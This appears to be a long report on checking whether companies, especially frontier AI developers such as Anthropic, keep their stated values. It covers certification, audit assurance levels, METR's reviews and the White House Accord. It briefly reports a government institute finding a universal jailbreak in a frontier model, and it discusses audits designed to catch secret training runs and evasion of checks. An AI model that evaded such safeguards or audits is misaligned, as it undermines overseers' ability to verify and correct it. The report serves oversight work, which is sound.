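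### How many organisations are certified, and how good the audits are

*LAAF* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence on uptake is thin, partly because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. NovelVista, which sells training in such standards, reports an industry estimate of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026, but cautions that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older standard for information security, but its 16 entries do not include the AI standard. If the estimate is roughly right, most organisations that claim responsible-AI values have no such certificate, so an assessor can infer almost nothing from the lack of one.

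Certifiers are still gaining approval from accreditation bodies, which check their competence. ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved DQS for the AI standard only in February 2026 (DQS, 2026). ANAB has also approved BSI, which already had British and Dutch accreditation. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) shows that India's accreditation board now uses ISO's 2025 rules to check certifiers.

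Those rules should improve the audits. They ban certifiers from consulting for their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. One year isn't much for judging whether a company understands a complicated model, though the team as a whole must have the right competence. For up to two years after 2025, the team leader may also count three information-security audits instead of the three AI management audits otherwise required. AWS received its first certificate before these rules appeared.

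Requirements for auditors are only indirect evidence of good audits. A study that re-audited certified organisations, or compared their products with those of similar uncertified organisations, would provide better evidence. A dispute over related certifications shows what could go wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for ISO 27001 and for SOC 2, a type of report on a service provider's controls. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports. Delve disputed the claims and attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

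These are allegations, and they concern other standards, although Delve also offers support with ISO 42001 in its AWS Marketplace listing. The incentives are similar for ISO 42001, because a customer who needs a certificate to close a sale may prefer the quickest audit. Anyone shown a certificate should ask who accredited the certifier, read the scope and request the statement of applicability. If the holder also shares the audit report, the reader can look for details specific to that company. A report that would fit any software firm if the name were changed is poor evidence, even if nobody forged anything.

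### What to settle in the contract

The buyer of an ethics-based audit can decide more of its terms than the buyer of a certificate, and so has more to settle in writing before the work starts. The contract should specify which version of the company's commitments the auditor will apply, the period she will examine, the products and suppliers included, and the kinds of information she will see. For the hiring-software company, the period should begin several months before staff heard about the audit, so that the auditor can compare ordinary reviews with those done while staff were preparing for her. The contract should also require her to report any refusal of access.

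The auditor should select the cases from a complete list. If the company has no inventory of its AI systems, the first task should be to make one, and the auditor should check it against purchasing records and the list of software releases. She could then examine every high-risk feature and a random sample of the rest. Managers often know of other interesting cases and may suggest them, but the report should keep those separate.

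The right to publish is harder to agree on. If every finding will become public, staff may say less and the company may ask for a narrower audit. But if the whole report stays private, the company can advertise that it "underwent an independent audit" and leave out that it did badly. A reasonable compromise is to let the company keep the full report private, but require it to publish the scope, the method of selecting cases, the main conclusions and any refusal of access if it mentions the audit in public. The auditor should also have the right to correct a misleading summary. A private report made sense for AstraZeneca, which wanted to improve its own governance, but a company that wants to persuade customers needs to publish more.

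Each audit finding should have an owner, a deadline and a test of whether the company has fixed the problem. If management rejects a recommendation, it should give the board its reasons. Under Schellman's timetable, the first surveillance audit takes place within twelve months of the certification decision, which may be too long for a company that releases ten AI features a month. Gomez and colleagues describe shorter, narrower reviews that take six to eight weeks, and a contract could require one after a serious incident or a change of the underlying model. The company should commit to the follow-up visit, and to paying for it, before it sees the first report. Otherwise it can respond to bad findings by hiring a different auditor.

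## Checking frontier AI companies from outside

The companies that build the most capable AI models are harder to check than the hypothetical hiring-software company. Their work affects far more people, but they have better reasons for secrecy, because stolen model weights could do great harm and details of their training methods would help competitors. Most people who want to know whether such a company keeps its promises depend on outsiders the company has given access to, or on what the company and its staff make public.

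### Four levels of assurance

A company's announcement that "independent experts assessed our model" could mean that the experts spent three weeks sending questions or two years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell the difference. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

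| Level | Time | What auditors see | Whom they interview | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system, with its safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Key staff, about the company's structure | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, and records of computing use, incidents and decisions | Staff in safety, security, policy and product, about how the company makes decisions in practice | That the parts they sample are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them |
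| 3. High | Several years | Any model, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Anyone relevant | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and the computing hardware | Anyone, at short notice | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks |

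For someone assessing a company's values, the biggest difference is between the first two levels. At level 1, auditors can't detect whether people do what the documents describe, so a company could pass with an excellent review procedure that nobody follows. Level 2 auditors can detect such gaps in the areas they examine. For example, Brundage and colleagues say they could conclude that a company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. But these auditors are looking for mistakes and sloppiness, and would probably miss a determined fraud.

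Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible when they wrote, partly because the technology wasn't ready. At these levels, auditors have to rule out secret training runs, so they must account for the company's computing power. Suppose a company's chips could have run for 100 million hours last quarter, and its records account for 88 million. The other 12 million hours could be idle time or an undisclosed training run. To tell which, auditors would need logs that the company can't alter and, for level 4, also hardware that can prove what it has run. Brundage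 and colleagues thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

The institutions that level 3 needs are missing too. Somebody other than the audited company has to pay, and an oversight body has to read the unredacted reports and inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US overseer of company auditors. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. But the group also publishes what each level fails to detect, which makes it harder to oversell the cheaper levels.

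### Why examine the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can be right about the model they tested but wrong about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

Auditors might examine only a developer's best-behaved system. The developer usually has many others, including research models, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the hiring-software company offered its ranking tool for audit, a clean result would not cover its other AI features.

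The system can also change after the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work this spring to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

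Parts of a system that are safe alone may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company can also protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the public safeguards.

Auditors therefore need to look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Understanding how it makes decisions helps them assess the rest, because they can better judge how far to trust a document when they know who wrote it and what that person stood to gain.

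Some failures are hard to find by testing a model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content). The company then raised its rating of one chemical and biological weapons risk. Auditors who checked operating records against the written procedure might have found the gap sooner.

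The AstraZeneca case showed that an audit of the organisation can't replace tests of its models. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to combine both kinds of work, which is one reason the higher levels take so long.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's claims about itself. In May 2026, it reviewed part of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and cited a survey of how its models were used. METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Assessors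 often have to report that a company is probably right but hasn't shown it.

A second, lighter review covered a different section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Such a review is still weaker evidence when the company holds a veto, because readers can't tell whether it has blocked other reviews.

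METR then got much deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like access". The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or was commercially sensitive.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. They held about 15 interviews and read internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

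Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined benchmark had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

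Staff opinion can be a poor measure of results. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster can still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

### What the comparison with the August report revealed

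Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version was less certain. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in that version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

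The public sentence was literally true of the central estimate, but a reader would probably have pictured something well below two. METR could correct that impression only because it saw both versions, since the public documents were not enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

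Some of this counts in Anthropic's favour. Its staff had recorded their doubts in the private version, and the company gave that version to outsiders who were free to criticise it, which would have been foolish if it were determined to mislead people. The episode suggests that an assessor who can see only a few documents should ask for the internal draft of a public claim. A company may soften its wording for many reasons, but she can start by asking about the differences between the two versions.

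### What readers still cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which is a good contract term. Readers know roughly what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

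Without that evidence, a reader is left with the benchmark analysis, which could support anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling. To narrow the range, the reader has to trust METR's judgement. It isn't clear which way Anthropic would prefer to shade the number, since an acceleration that alarms regulators might please investors.

Readers also can't check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to examine this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may be the most important omission in the exercise for judging the company's values, because computing power is expensive and time used on one project isn't available for another. Anthropic may have had a good reason, and some work serves both purposes, but an assessor should count the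 question as unanswered.

METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The work resembled a level 2 audit in its length and use of interviews, but its question was narrower. Brinsa reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. At level 2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests to guard against mistaken or selectively reported scores. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

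A committee of the British parliament has since asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR but would not hand over the missing material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

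That is a good argument, since Anthropic's stated concern was that other developers would benefit. The company could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians would need help to interpret the data. It could address both objections by letting a few members read the report in a secure room with an expert present.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena the company. He praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, as do others who dislike the redactions. A company that lets in no evaluator gets no headlines about missing evidence, so outsiders who criticize only visible redactions will encourage companies to refuse outside evaluation.

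### The White House Accord

METR's work depended on one company's consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is meant to make outside checks routine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the Accord, each company sets up internal controls and has an internal team to monitor risks. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response.

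The Accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies have now agreed with the administration:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for these safeguards, and aim for the board committee to meet and review compliance |

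The pledges are voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due, so an auditor who signs in December may not know which standards she will apply. She should insist on a contract clause that lets her reject criteria too vague to audit.

Some of these commitments are easy to test, such as having a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The last one is almost impossible to break because it uses the verb "aim". The bigger problem is that three weeks of level 1 work and several years at level 3 would both count as hiring an outside auditor.

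Supporters can fairly say the Accord improves on the voluntary commitments of 2023, which left it unclear what would count as compliance. The Accord's commitments have dates, and the six companies are easy to compare because they share a deadline. Anthropic mentions the Accord in explaining its work with outside evaluators, but METR's team had started there on 12 August, almost seven weeks before the signing, so that example can't be credited to the Accord.

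Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also welcomes the Accord, but argues that it has a critical gap. It does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers might then read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation.

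Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would probably gain from the rules she proposes. Her diagnosis is still sound, and Brundage and colleagues also want companies to disclose financial relationships and to be barred from choosing an auditor for its leniency. Her remedies need more scrutiny, because if regulators based qualifications on the experience of accounting and security firms, they could exclude small nonprofits that know more about frontier models. Desai says neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

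Once the companies have named their auditors, an outsider should ask each company what its auditor may examine, who chose that scope, whether the auditor has sold the company other services, and what the auditor can publish if the findings are bad. A company that refuses to answer can hardly expect anyone to rely on the audit, though the refusal doesn't prove that the audit was weak.

### What outsiders can judge from public material

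Someone with no access can start with the company's own publications. Anthropic's August report has sections on how its safety policy has changed since the previous report and on the scope of its redactions. The section on changes saves readers work, but the company decides how to describe them, so it is worth keeping dated copies and comparing the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, did this for the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous. He thought the new wording of the AI research threshold was harder to parse but fine. The threshold for new biological weapons had become narrower, because it covered only whether a model could replace scarce human experts and left out other ways it might help, so a model could in principle cross the old threshold without crossing the new one.

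Independent scorers do this kind of reading for many companies at once. Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes letter grades from a panel of experts. Scorecards help readers compare what companies disclose, and a bad grade can embarrass a company into publishing more. But a scorecard has the same weaknesses as its sources. In August, a scorer with only Anthropic's public report would have had to record an acceleration of less than two.

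The total grade also depends on weights that few readers look up. Suppose a company scores 90% for its published policies and 30% for evidence that it follows them. If the two parts count equally, its total is 60%. If policies count four times as much, its total is 78%. The separate scores are more informative than the total, and the score for evidence matters more when judging whether a company applies its values.

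Staff can reveal facts that no published document contains. For example, the public learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India because a former OpenAI researcher spoke to a newspaper. Outsiders should treat such a disclosure as a lead, record separately what the person saw and what they only heard, and look for a document or a second witness to confirm it. A lack of disclosures is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since people may fear for their careers or have signed agreements not to talk.

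### When a company withdraws a commitment

Comparing dated versions of a policy also shows which promises a company has dropped. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing mainly that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe.

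Critics think this removed the part of the promise that mattered. A company doesn't need a commitment to stop when everyone else does, because it loses little by stopping then. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision. The statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures by the 24th, also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

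The timing fits both accounts. METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, about five months after the change. A company with weak values would drop a demanding promise shortly before it might have to keep it, but an honest company might not discover that a promise was unworkable until it had to plan how to keep it.

The company's later actions are more informative. If it believes that pausing is futile unless other companies pause too, it should work for joint limits, including ones that would slow its own research. White points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and in December proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. We would expect such proposals if the revision was honest. They are still fairly weak evidence, because essays are easy to write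 and a company can support a law that it doesn't expect to pass. Support for a specific bill that would delay one of its own models would be stronger evidence.

The direction of a company's policy revisions matters as well. If an honest company were equally likely to tighten or loosen its policy each time, four revisions in a row would all loosen it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Such a run justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because a change in circumstances, such as a new competitor, could push several revisions in the same direction.

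An assessor with inside access could learn much more, starting with when someone at Anthropic first argued that unilateral pauses were counterproductive. A memo from 2024, when no model was near the limit, would support the company's account, but one written the week after a worrying test would not. She would also ask who objected, how they were answered, and whether the company considered a smaller change, such as keeping the pause for the most severe dangers. If dropping the promise saved the company money or time, she could check whether any of the savings went into safety, which is another reason to regret the abandoned check on computing power.

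Outsiders can't tell from public evidence whether the change reflected weak values or an honest change of mind. But the original promise was less binding than many readers had assumed, because the company could rewrite it alone and at any time. Companies can change most published AI policies the same way, so outsiders should give those policies less weight unless a law or contract limits such changes.

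### Laws on disclosure and whistleblowing

California has begun to set such limits with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but within 30 days of any material change they must publish the new version and a justification, which others can later test. They may redact trade secrets but must, as far as possible, describe what they removed and why, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

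New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets similar publication requirements and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but its Code of Practice asks them to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary.

Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies is limited. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the existing whistleblower directive was due to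 cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. It protects people who report breaches of law, so an employee whose company has broken only its own published values may not qualify.

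## Combining the evidence into a judgement

An assessor who has read the records, tested the review gate and talked to staff will probably have mixed evidence. At the hypothetical hiring-software company, reviewers stopped one feature and changed others, but some features reached customers with no review on record. The assessor needs to know what kind of failure each finding suggests before she decides how much it should count.

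### Two kinds of decoupling

Researchers who study organisations distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but its staff don't follow it. In means-ends decoupling, the staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its aim. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first kind with a school principal, who can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers apply it.

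Shipping a feature without a fairness review is policy-practice decoupling. Reviewing every feature on time but comparing the wrong groups is means-ends decoupling. Stricter enforcement would fix the first problem but only waste more time on the second.

According to *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of the research, the second kind has become more common and does more damage, but most scholars still focus on the first. Growing demands for transparency push organisations to do what their policies require, whether or not it works. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this problem, called means-ends decoupling, because its results are hard to measure. If they are right, as outsiders get better at checking whether companies follow their procedures, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from procedures that are followed but don't work.

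Interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) support the idea. The 26 interviewees, all in the US, worked on AI ethics at technology companies or recently had. At the more advanced companies, ethics reviews had become a normal part of releasing a product, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to flag results that a team might have cherry-picked. But the reviews often failed to change the product. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

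Ahlawat and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Measuring a bias doesn't interfere with the product team's plans, but fixing it may delay the launch, so ethics staff have far more control over measurement than over fixes. An assessor who counts completed measurements will therefore overestimate the ethics staff's influence.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

Audits can suffer from the same problem. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine. According to a summary of the research by LSE, his university, organisations were introducing performance measures to make themselves "auditable".

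At the hiring-software company, this could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the best part of a fairness review is a half-hour argument between the reviewer and the engineers, which leaves no record. The auditor asks for evidence, so the company introduces a form. A year later, everyone is filling in the form and no longer has time for the argument, so the reviews are worse even though the audit result has improved.

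Power later gave a more favourable account in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). He accepts that audit trails can undermine an organisation's values but argues that they can also make those values visible. He quotes an accounting scholar's example from hospitals, where the cost of caring for a patient was only an economist's idea until accountants recorded it. Similarly, somebody has to record the gap between older and younger applicants before anyone can ask a manager about it.

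An assessor can check whether an audit has become a ritual by looking at what happened to its recommendations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out. That figure includes anyone who had even one recommendation rejected, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations organisations ignored. But if a company has ignored every important recommendation for three years, the audit is probably just for show.

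*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) favours such audits but says they can't guarantee good outcomes, which also depend on justifiable values and sincere intentions.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when ethics becomes, in the words of *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Some definitions depend on the company's motives, which an outsider can rarely establish. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, by Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, instead defines ethics washing by behaviour, as advertising a commitment to ethics without acting closely enough in line with it. By that definition, a company that behaves badly but never mentions ethics is not ethics washing. Publishing principles is not suspicious in itself. *Guardrails versus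 Gatekeepers* (2025) similarly distinguishes ethics washing from genuine commitment by the gap between a company's principles and its regular practice.

Biddle and colleagues focus mainly on ethics offices that exist for show. Their example is an advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's developers could ignore. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office has real influence only if closing it would seriously disrupt the company's work. An assessor can ask whether the office may refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments comply.

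The hiring-software company's reviewers stopped a feature, so they aren't there only for show. But Biddle and colleagues also describe a "selectively committed" office, which has real authority but lets products ship without review when deadlines are tight. The people involved may sincerely believe the product is safe. Whether this counts as ethics washing depends on how far the company's conduct falls short of its advertising, and Biddle and colleagues don't say how large the gap must be.

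*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that formally exists but loses influence as competition increases. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and reports. All four face intense competition, so the comparison can't show that competition caused the problems. Competition also can't be the only cause of poor practice, since Do-Ngoc and Carmel found large differences among people whose work centred on a social purpose. To check for ethics suppression, it is still useful to compare how often reviewers get their way in quiet months and in the weeks before a big launch.

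The opposite mistake is to dismiss every ethical commitment as public relations. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against both.

### Whether an empty commitment can still help

Defenders of published principles often reply that even a commitment made for show gives staff something to hold the company to. Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Several interviewees had introduced reviews that were optional at first, and one described "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to attend. The reviews later became compulsory, with support from leadership, and gave ethics staff more bargaining power. So a weak procedure can become stronger, at least when senior people support it.

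A recent dispute at Google shows what can happen when the leadership wants something else. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying from inside the company to stop it from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He raised the matter with senior people and proposed a framework, which he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to pressure, but then it signed the deal. Turner says Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted that Google's AI principles hadn't changed.

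Turner was a party to the dispute, so his account gives only one side, but he wasn't the only person to object. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report based on conversations with several DeepMind workers, some of whom had recently resigned. The principles may have helped staff to argue and to explain why they left, but didn't stop the deal. If managers and staff can disagree about whether the principles allow a military contract, the principles are too vague to settle the matter.

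Staff also need to be free to tell people outside the company when it breaks a commitment, because otherwise the commitment is of little use to them. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say publicly.

One failure doesn't refute the reply. Successes are harder to see, because a manager who drops a bad idea after a colleague quotes the principles is unlikely to publicise it. An assessor can ask staff when someone last used the company's values in an argument, and who won. If nobody can remember an example, the commitment probably isn't helping them much.

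### Weighing each item

An assessor can decide how much an item of evidence should count by estimating how likely it would be if the company applied its value, and how likely it would be if the company only displayed that value. She can then use the ratio of the two estimates to decide how far to change her mind.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a company applies its fairness value. She thinks 90 in 100 companies that apply the value would have a complete policy file, as would 60 in 100 that only display it. Finding the file therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which makes it 60% likely that the company applies the value. She then finds a documented delay that cost the company a sale. She would expect to find one at 50 in 100 companies that apply the value and 10 in 100 that only display it, so this multiplies the odds by five. If the two items are independent,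 the odds are now 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

She should use the same numbers when she looks for something and doesn't find it:

| Evidence | Likelihood if applied | Likelihood if displayed | Even odds become, if she finds it | Even odds become, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete policy file | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Documented, costly delay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 36% |

On these numbers, a missing policy file is much more informative than a complete one, because nearly every serious company has a policy file. This would not be true of a six-person startup, where even a conscientious team might not have written anything down. The absence of a delay is only modest evidence against the company, since half the companies that apply the value wouldn't have had one either.

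Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer serious questions about them, so a refusal is some reason to suspect ethics washing. But a sincere company may fail to answer because its press office is slow.

Other evidence is hard to interpret. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, and that critics fear the team will lose access and independence. A company that wanted to sideline the team might do this, but so might one that wanted it to work across the whole business. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that Google holds its values. If she thinks the move is twice as likely at a company that only displays its values as at one that holds them, her confidence should fall to 33%. She would learn more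 by finding out whether the team still sees models before launch.

All these likelihoods are guesses. If the delay were only slightly more common at sincere companies, say 0.3 against 0.2, the final figure would fall from 88% to 69%. The assessor should write down her estimates before she sees the evidence, and ask a colleague to do the same. If the conclusion depends on whose numbers they use, they need more evidence.

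### Items from the same source

The 88% figure assumes that the policy file and the delay are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of company it is, finding one doesn't make the other more likely. Without that condition, multiplying the odds gives the wrong answer. For example, a company that can write one policy document for show can write ten, so once the first exists, the other nine are about equally likely at both kinds of company and add almost nothing. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of the ten would still raise even odds to about 98%.

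Pieces of evidence from one source are rarely independent, because whatever makes one of them misleading usually affects the rest. If the same compliance officer wrote the policy file and the note about the delay, and her job depends on a good audit, both could make the team look better than it is.

The remedy is triangulation, or checking one kind of evidence against others that could fail for different reasons. The assessor could check the delay against the delivery system's dates, an annoyed customer's email and the account of an engineer who has since left the company. The compliance officer would find it hard to influence all of these. If the assessor can't find a second source, she should treat everything from the first as one piece of evidence.

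### More than two explanations

Considering only "applied" and "only displayed" leaves out the selectively committed company, which can badly distort the result. Suppose the assessor considers all three explanations equally likely before she looks at the hiring-software company. She then estimates how likely two of her findings would be under each explanation: that at least 30 of the 120 features had a late or unrecorded review, and that interviews and records together confirmed that a review had changed three features.

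| Explanation | Likelihood of 30 or more late or unrecorded reviews | Likelihood of three confirmed changes | Both | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the value consistently | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 4% |
| Applies it when convenient | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 85% |
| Only displays it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 11% |

If she had left out the middle row, she would have concluded that the company was 74% likely to be only displaying the value. With that row included, the most likely explanation by far is that the company takes fairness seriously until a deadline approaches. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If a company that only displays the value had a 0.3 chance of producing three confirmed changes, the middle explanation would still be 70% likely.

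She can also test this explanation. It becomes more likely if the late reviews cluster before trade fairs and the ends of quarters. If they are spread evenly over the year, the company may just have too few reviewers.

### The verdict on the 120 features

A verdict on each claim is more useful to a customer or a manager than a judgement about the company as a whole. The assessor should mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined. "Undetermined" means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, and she shouldn't treat it as a polite no.

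| Claim | Verdict | Confidence | Main reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a fairness review | Supported | Very high | Completed reviews exist, and staff describe them independently | At the follow-up visit, ask for the latest completed review |
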